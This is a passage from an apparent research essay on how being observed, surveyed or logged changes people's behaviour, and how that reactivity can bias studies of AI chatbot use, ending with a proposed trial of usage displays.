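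Behavior can change at the start of a study for reasons other than reactivity. *Hawthorne Effect with Transient Behavioral and Biochemical Changes* reports a trial for obese adults who regularly slept too little. Their sleep improved between screening and random assignment, before anyone had received the treatment. The researchers attribute this to the attention that came with taking part, but regression to the mean could also explain it, since the trial recruited people who slept badly. It could likewise explain an early drop in AI use in a study that recruited heavy users.

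### Answering questions

A questionnaire can change behaviour even if nobody watches what people do afterwards. In *Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates*, Zwane, Zinman and colleagues (2011) report five field studies in which they randomly chose some people to survey about their health or household finances. They then measured whether people used a related product, without relying on self-reports. Surveys increased the use of water treatment products and the take-up of medical insurance, but had no detectable effect on borrowing in the two studies of small loans.

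According to the World Bank's *Sometimes a survey interview bequeaths more than the token gift of appreciation*, surveyed households in one of the insurance studies, in the Philippines, were 25% more likely to take out a policy, even when the offer came several months after the interview. No more than six of the survey's hundreds of questions were about insurance, and the households didn't know that the study was continuing, so they can't have been trying to please an observer. Zwane and colleagues suggest that the questions drew people's attention to a need they had neglected. People deciding whether to borrow may already be thinking hard about money, which would explain why a survey made no difference to them.

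Stango and Zinman (2014), in *Limited and Varying Consumer Attention*, found something similar among American bank customers. A market research firm had permission to collect the account records of all 7,448 people in the sample, and it sometimes invited them to take online surveys without saying what the surveys were about. Six of the surveys mentioned overdrafts, but most did not. Because everyone was already being tracked, any effect of the surveys came on top of the effect of tracking.

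People were 3.7 percentage points less likely to pay an overdraft fee in a month when they took one of those six surveys, compared with a usual rate of 30%. In five of the six, no more than 5% of the questions mentioned overdrafts, and none of the surveys told people anything about their own accounts. People avoided the fees by making fewer debit transactions and cancelling automatic payments, not by keeping more money in the account. Questions about related subjects, such as controlling spending, checking balances and other bank fees, also affected overdrafts, but questions about unrelated ones, such as gift cards and car loans, did not.

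The British annual summaries, by contrast, gave customers figures about their own accounts but didn't change what they paid. Drawing people's attention to a cost may sometimes have more effect than giving them a number. But Stango and Zinman could not randomly assign the surveys. People chose whether to take one, and the estimate is valid only if they couldn't guess the topic beforehand.

### Why the estimates for questions have shrunk

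Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. In the first demonstration, from 1980, some people predicted whether they would do something socially desirable. Later, 31% of them reported doing it, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction. Researchers have since run many more tests, and the average effect is far smaller.

*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) pooled 116 published tests. *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016) covered more kinds of question and included unpublished studies. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) included only randomised trials about health, and separately examined the six whose researchers had registered their plans in advance.

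| Review | What it pooled | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | 116 tests of questions about intentions or predictions | 0.24 |
| Wilding and colleagues | 94 tests of any kind of question | 0.14 |
| Miles and colleagues | 43 randomised health trials | 0.06 |
| Miles and colleagues | The 6 preregistered trials among them | −0.02 (could be chance) |

An effect of 0.06 would put the average person who answered questions ahead of about 52% of those who didn't. Wilding and colleagues found smaller effects in more carefully controlled studies, and Miles and colleagues found signs that trials with no effect were less likely to be published. But the 22 health trials with the lowest risk of bias still had an average effect of 0.07. The preregistered trials also varied a great deal, so an average near zero doesn't mean questions never change behaviour. Rodrigues,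 French and Sniehotta (2016), commenting on the review by Wood and colleagues, thought the case for using questions to improve public health was limited.

The effect also depends on the behaviour. Wood and colleagues found larger effects for behaviours that are easy and socially desirable. In the review by Miles and colleagues, questions increased physical activity by 0.21 standard deviations, but their effect on drinking was 0.03 and could have been chance. Asking an AI for fewer verdicts is closer to drinking less than to exercising more, because it means cutting back.

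One explanation is that being asked about a behaviour makes people more aware of their existing attitude to it. Wilding and colleagues cite studies in which questions made people with a negative attitude to a behaviour less likely to do it. Asking about AI could then lead the manager to use it less if she feels uneasy about it, and lead an enthusiastic colleague to use it more. Wood and colleagues found little support for this explanation or the main alternatives across the tests they pooled.

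### Keeping the record and looking at it

Researchers can seal a pedometer so that the wearer can't see the count, which lets them separate the effects of observation, recording and feedback. In *Increasing Our Understanding of Reactivity to Pedometers in Adults*, Clemes and Parker (2009) had 63 people wear one for four separate weeks. In the first week, participants believed that the device monitored their posture. The researchers then told them what it was and varied the order of the other three weeks.

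| Week | Average steps a day (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Sealed device, which people thought monitored posture | 8,400 |
| Sealed device, which people knew counted steps | 8,800 |
| Visible count | 9,200 |
| Visible count, written in a diary each day | 9,600 |

People walked about 15% more in the diary week than in the posture week, when they didn't know that anyone was counting their steps. Knowing about the count, seeing it and writing it down each seem to have contributed a similar amount. The effect of knowing is the least certain, because the posture week always came first and people may have walked less that week for other reasons. Even so, anyone comparing only those two weeks would have attributed the whole 15% to the diary, when most of it came from knowing about the count and seeing it.

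The shower trial also separated these sources, because every home had a meter. Seeing the figures had a much larger effect there (22%). Chen's planned Douyin trial would separate them by collecting the control group's phone records only at the end.

People may also stop looking at a record. Murtagh, Gatersleben and Uzzell (2014), in *20∶60∶20*, interviewed 21 households that had owned an electricity display for more than six months, and only four still consulted it. Some had been saving energy before they got the display, and did so without looking at it. Interviews with so few households can't show how often people stop looking, but they suggest that a long trial may measure the effect of a display that most participants ignore.

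### Phones and AI

Fewer studies have directly tested reactivity on digital devices. In *Somebody's Watching Me*, Toth and Trifonova (2021) studied 25 people with an Android tracking app that could also read a log the phone had kept before the app was installed, which provided a record of behaviour from before people knew about the tracking. The average app session became shorter during the week of tracking. This would fit with people being a little embarrassed about long sessions, but a study of 25 people over two weeks can't rule out ordinary week-to-week variation.

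A larger phone trial by Allcott and colleagues suggests that any such effect doesn't keep growing. The control group might have cut back on phone use when they installed the tracking app, before the researchers had a baseline, but they didn't keep cutting back after that.

People may react differently again when they think a machine will learn from what they do. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments that tested this. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. The researchers told some of the people receiving offers that their choices would train an AI to make proposals.

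People who were told their choices would train an AI rejected unfair offers more often, giving up money to teach the AI to be fair. They did so even when they wouldn't benefit from the AI's training. When they played again later, after the researchers told them their choices would no longer train an AI, they still rejected more unfair offers than people who had never been told about training.

People have a reason to look good when an observer is only recording what they do. If an AI is learning from them, they have a reason to set an example, and may behave in ways they otherwise wouldn't. But a request to reformat a spreadsheet has no obvious lesson to teach, unlike an ultimatum game. The manager might word a question about her sister more carefully if she thought it would train a model, but she has little reason to change how she asks for a formula.

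### How long it lasts and when it is absent

The effect of being observed can fade within hours. McCambridge and colleagues describe a study in which researchers sat in on doctors' consultations. Patients' reports of the quality of their care rose by 13% when the researchers arrived, then returned to the earlier level after 10 to 15 consultations. Doctors can't easily keep up an unusual effort all day, and they probably get used to having someone in the room. By the same reasoning, a log that runs unseen for weeks should affect people mainly at the start.

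The effects of a single questionnaire are small and can fade. In a trial of more than 12,000 people due for bowel cancer screening, 54.4% of those who received a questionnaire with their test kit had taken the test within six weeks, compared with 51.9% of the others. By six months the gap had narrowed from 2.5 to 1.8 percentage points, and the remaining gap could have been due to chance.

Repeated questions seem to have longer-lasting effects. In Kenya, people interviewed every two weeks were much more likely to chlorinate their water than people interviewed every six months. Stango and Zinman estimate that each overdraft survey a person had taken in the previous two years lowered their chance of paying a fee in a given month by 1.7 percentage points. Only two of the studies that McCambridge and colleagues reviewed found effects beyond six months. Both had assessed people repeatedly, but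 both relied on self-reports, so participants may have changed their answers more than their behaviour. *Research participation effects* warns that repeated data collection gives a long-running study more opportunity to alter what it measures.

Being logged or filling in a questionnaire probably shifts everyday behaviour that people can easily change by a few percent. The shift is perhaps 10 to 20% while someone is obviously watching or people are keeping their own count, though the larger figures come mostly from small or poorly controlled studies.

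Being studied sometimes has no detectable effect, particularly when doing better takes skill as well as effort. When obstetricians knew that researchers were checking their estimates of babies' weights, 68.5% of the estimates were within 10% of the true weight, compared with 67.9% before the study. In a randomised trial, academics who knew they were in a study of peer review wrote no better reviews than academics who didn't know. Spotting a plausible error in an AI's answer may be similar. Someone who knows that researchers are watching can easily send fewer messages or check more answers, but she may still not recognise which answers are wrong.

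## How reactivity can distort studies of AI use

Suppose the project manager joins a study of AI use and stops asking the assistant about her sister because she knows researchers will read her messages. The researchers will underestimate how many personal questions she usually asks. If they are testing a usage display, they may also misjudge its effect, since she changed her behaviour before she saw it. If she and others with the same concern refuse to take part instead, the sample will over-represent people who mind less about their privacy.

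### Studies that change how much people use AI

People adjust their AI use when others can see it. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people in Korea who shared accounts for services such as ChatGPT, and interviewed 36 account sharers. The other users could often open their chats, so people subtly changed what they did. The interviews can't measure how large these changes were. Shared accounts also distort logs directly. One interviewee knew of ten people using a single account, and a log would count them as one very heavy user.

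A study can also set how much people use AI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, with little change from week to week, so the average reflects the instruction more than their habits. Comparisons between the randomly assigned versions are more informative. People spent 4.35 minutes a day with the text version and 6.16 with an expressive voice. But every group used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a small fall in loneliness came from ChatGPT or from something else, such as the holidays.

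### How surveys can hide part of a display's effect

If researchers survey everyone in a trial in the same way, the effect of the surveys sometimes cancels out. Suppose people normally make 50 requests a week, a display alone would cut this to 40, and a weekly survey about AI use alone would cut it to 46. If the two effects add up, people with both will make 36 requests. Researchers will compare this with the 46 requests made by people who are only surveyed, and correctly find that the display cuts use by 10.

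But someone who has just seen a chart of her AI use may not need a survey to remind her of it. If the surveys add nothing once the display is there, people with both will make 40 requests. The trial will then show a cut of only 6, because the surveys alone will have reduced the control group's use to 46. A company's ordinary customers don't fill in weekly surveys, so the display would cut their use by the full 10.

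The surveys can also make the display's effect look larger than it is. If they make people take the display more seriously, people who get both might make 33 requests, and the measured cut would be 13.

| How the effects combine | Neither | Display only | Surveys only | Both | Cut from display without surveys | Cut from display with surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 50 | 40 | 46 | 36 | 10 | 10 |
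| They overlap | 50 | 40 | 46 | 40 | 10 | 6 |
| Surveys strengthen the display | 50 | 40 | 46 | 33 | 10 | 13 |

Researchers can tell these cases apart by randomly assigning people to all four groups, which psychologists call a Solomon four-group design. They still need to measure the unsurveyed people's AI use in a way those people don't notice, such as through the service's own logs. They could also collect histories at the end, as Chen's planned Douyin trial does with phone records.

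The drawback is that this design can require many participants. If weekly requests have a standard deviation of 30, a study with about 440 people across the four groups would have an 80% chance of detecting the display's average effect in the overlapping case, which is 8 requests. Having the same chance of detecting the difference between a cut of 10 and a cut of 6 would take about 7,000 people.

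Small studies often combine measurement and display in a way that makes their effects impossible to separate. *From Perception to Action* (2026) describes a five-day test in which 11 regular chatbot users had displays of the energy their prompts used. Every day they also answered questions about their awareness and how much the displays influenced them. Any change in their use could have come from the displays, the questions or knowing that the system was logging each prompt. The participants came from the researchers' personal and professional networks, so they may also have wanted the displays to work.

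Some precautions against reactivity take little effort. Researchers can question one group and observe another, as Yu and colleagues did, or ask their questions before showing people a report, as Cheng and colleagues did.

### Who declines to take part

Researchers often worry that heavy or embarrassed users will refuse to share their chats. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) supports the worry about heavy users. Of the 1,131 American users of Character.AI surveyed, 237 donated their chat histories. Among otherwise similar people, more intensive users were less likely to donate. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the table and its caption both show this result.) People who were more willing to confide in chatbots, however, were more likely to donate. The donated chats may therefore understate how heavily people use the app and overstate how much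 they confide in it.

People who agree to take part in a study may still withhold embarrassing messages. The consent form for the two-week chatbot study in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) lets participants redact any query, which the researchers then delete. Zhang and colleagues also let people remove sensitive material before uploading it. People should have this choice, but they could remove the requests that a study of over-reliance needs. Researchers could at least report how many messages participants redacted.

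Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They asked 767 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories to also share their records from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. The 425 who agreed had used ChatGPT almost as much as the 342 who didn't, with medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day. But everyone in this comparison had already donated their chats. Of the 2,884 people eligible for the first study, 2,117 did not complete it and donate, so there are no histories for them.

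### Which methods are most exposed

Methods differ in how often they remind people that someone is studying them. The ranking below is a judgement, because no study has compared all five methods directly.

| Method, from most to least exposed to reactivity | What might change behaviour | What might be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Diaries and repeated surveys | People keep having to think about their AI use | Uses that people forget or don't admit to |
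| Browser extensions and logging apps | Installing the tool tells people that it is recording them | Other browsers and devices |
| Chats collected with consent as people write them | A notice appears before the first message | Private questions that people take elsewhere |
| Donated histories | Nothing, for messages written before recruitment | People who decline, deleted chats, other assistants |
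| Company logs | Nothing specific to the study | Excluded customers, other assistants |

Data from the first weeks of using a logging app are the most doubtful. *Beyond Screen Time* (2026) notes that in a Danish study of social media, installing the app may have changed people's behaviour during a baseline period without any intervention. An earlier study found that participants largely forgot about such an app, so the effect may fade, but the Danish data can't show how large the effect was.

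For *WildChat*, the best-known collection of chats gathered with consent, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed, twice, that the researchers could publish the conversations. At least one of two automated filters still flagged about 10% of users' messages as toxic, and most of what one of the filters flagged was sexual. Users didn't need an account, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that this anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid elsewhere. People who think nobody can identify them may care less that researchers will read their chats.

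Chat histories written before recruitment avoid reactivity altogether. For *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), Ammari, Chen and colleagues used flyers to recruit 36 students at an American university and paid them $10 each to export everything they had ever asked ChatGPT. Recruitment began in October 2023, but the histories went back to December 2022, so the earlier messages could not have been reactions to the study. To keep this advantage, researchers can discard any messages participants wrote after first hearing of the study.

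The sample is still self-selected, because it includes only students who responded to a flyer and were willing to hand over a year of chats for $10. Donated histories also come from particular services. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which collected histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, stresses that it studies ChatGPT and not AI use in general. It leaves out people who mainly use Gemini or the assistant inside WhatsApp.

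### Anthropic's pilot and the dashboard that followed

Reactivity affects company logs the least, but outsiders can rarely study them. In 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot in which research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR designed studies of how people use Claude. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote questions, such as what task the user was working on, and Claude answered them for every conversation. The researchers saw only categories and totals, not the conversations themselves. Anthropic revealed the dates of the sample only afterwards, so users couldn't have changed their behaviour in response to the studies.

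The sample was still selective. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), it covered only the Free, Pro and Max plans, with no business customers. METR's study of Claude Code included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Those people knew that an AI might learn from what they did, and in experiments by Treiman and colleagues, knowing this changed how people played the ultimatum game.

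Nobody could check Claude's answers against the conversations, so the researchers first tested their questions on WildChat. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories for Claude, because WildChat has more casual and creative use.

The Stanford group found that people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. But the conversations it studied, like other chat histories, often don't show what people did with an answer afterwards.

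The pilot's sample predates Claude's usage dashboard, which Anthropic launched on 9 July, so the dashboard can't have affected it. Nor can it have affected another Anthropic analysis, which covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April. A later sample from the same three plans as the pilot's could be affected, because Anthropic offers the dashboard on all three.

How far the dashboard could shift a trend depends on how many people look at it and how much they change their behavior. Suppose 10% of users look at their recap and cut their late-night conversations by a fifth. If they used to average as many of these conversations as everyone else, the total would fall by 2%. If Anthropic opened the recap automatically and half of all users responded this way, the total would fall by 10%. Researchers who didn't know about the change might conclude that people were losing interest in talking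 to AI at night.

A dashboard could also make the logs a less accurate record of how people use Claude. If someone follows its advice to store background information in a Project, her messages become shorter, and she may appear to be giving Claude less context. If she moves her questions about her sister to incognito chats to keep them out of her recap, a study that excludes those chats will find fewer personal questions, even though she asks as many as before.

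Following the same people over time would help separate such changes from the arrival of new users, but each study in the pilot drew its own sample. Anthropic could also withhold the dashboard from a random 5% of users. Comparing them with everyone else would show how much of a trend came from the dashboard.

### Is reactivity too small to matter?

In studies that describe how people use AI, selection and faulty self-reports are probably much bigger problems than reactivity. Logging people's use or giving them a questionnaire seems to shift their everyday behaviour by a few percent, while differences between groups of users are far larger.

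Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed nearly 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months. Individual users changed little. Their messages became 6 to 10% more complex, for example, while the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. Recruiting too many heavy users could therefore distort a study's results much more than slightly changing every participant's behaviour would.

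Hicke and Tomlinson also compared Copilot with WildChat, where they found that highly proficient users were overrepresented. By the end of the periods they studied, simple factual questions made up 49% of tasks on Copilot but only 17% on WildChat. Selection can't explain the whole gap, because Copilot was part of a search engine, where people tend to ask such questions.

Self-reports can differ even more from the records. When Sehgal and colleagues asked people on Prolific, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study there. Among the weekly ChatGPT users who donated their records, 68% had done so. These were different groups, but about 63% of the people surveyed also used ChatGPT weekly. If those people resembled the donors, at least 43% of everyone surveyed should have said yes.

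People don't seem to have hidden much from the researchers, because a method that concealed individual answers produced a similar figure (14%). Many may have forgotten using ChatGPT, since the donors averaged more than 1,700 submissions each and had used its help on only 1% of them. The 68% may also be somewhat too high, because one mistake by the software that classified the chats was enough to count someone as having used AI.

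Reactivity can be large, however. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026) cites another hospital study, in which staff cleaned their hands 3.75 times an hour when observed and 1.48 times when not. Hand hygiene is easy to improve on the spot, and staff know what the observer wants to see. A log that runs in the background is much less intrusive, but a nightly diary about asking AI for verdicts would share some features with the hospital study.

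The objection is weakest for trials of usage displays. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so selection affects whom the result applies to but doesn't bias the comparison. Logs remove the errors in self-reports. But neither prevents a survey from having some of the display's effect on the control group, and the display's effect may be no larger than the survey's. The postcards that only told people they were in an electricity study reduced electricity use about as much as home energy reports did. A bias of two or three percentage points hardly matters when estimating how many people use AI every day, but it could hide a display's entire effect.

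### A trial that could settle the question

A trial of whether usage displays reduce over-reliance would need an AI company's cooperation. The company could invite users to join a general research programme, in which they agree to let researchers analyse their logs and sometimes offer them paid tasks. Participants would know that studies take place, but not that one concerns usage displays. The researchers would explain the trial afterwards and let participants withdraw their data.

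The company would then give a random half of these people a display that opens by itself once a month, so that the result doesn't depend on who looks for it in the settings. Its logs would record everyone's use in the background, starting two months before the display appears. A random half of each group would also answer monthly surveys, creating the four groups needed to detect an overlap. Anthropic's pilot shows that outsiders can design studies of company logs, but this trial would also need to link each person's records over time.

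The researchers would also need to track use of other assistants, since 76.5% of the donors in the study by Sehgal and colleagues used another chatbot more than once a month. They could do this by asking everyone to export their histories from rival services at the end, which would avoid reminding people of the study while it was running. They should check whether people with the display were more likely to refuse, since that would bias the comparison.

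To measure over-reliance in the usual sense, the researchers would need to plant errors, as Liu and colleagues did. They couldn't do this in people's real conversations, where a false delivery date or medical fact could do harm. They could instead invite participants to paid tasks that seem unrelated to the display and in which an assistant gives some plausible wrong answers. They should count both the wrong answers people accept and the right ones they reject.

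Each person should do these tasks only once, since anyone who notices a planted error will be on guard the next time. Different random subsets could do them one, three and six months after the display first appears. If people normally accept half of the planted errors and the display reduces this to 45%, researchers who plant one error per person would need about 1,600 people each with and without the display at each point to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planting several errors per person would reduce the number of people needed.

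The six months matter because the savings from early energy reports faded between one report and the next. After six months, the company could turn off the display for a random half of the people who had it, to see whether any improvement lasts without it.

Over-reliance in the broader sense is harder to test, because researchers have to ask people which work and decisions they want to keep for themselves. Asking at the start may change what people do, but by the end the display may already have changed what they want. Researchers could ask a random part of each group at the start and the rest at the end, then check whether the display appears to help the people asked at both times.
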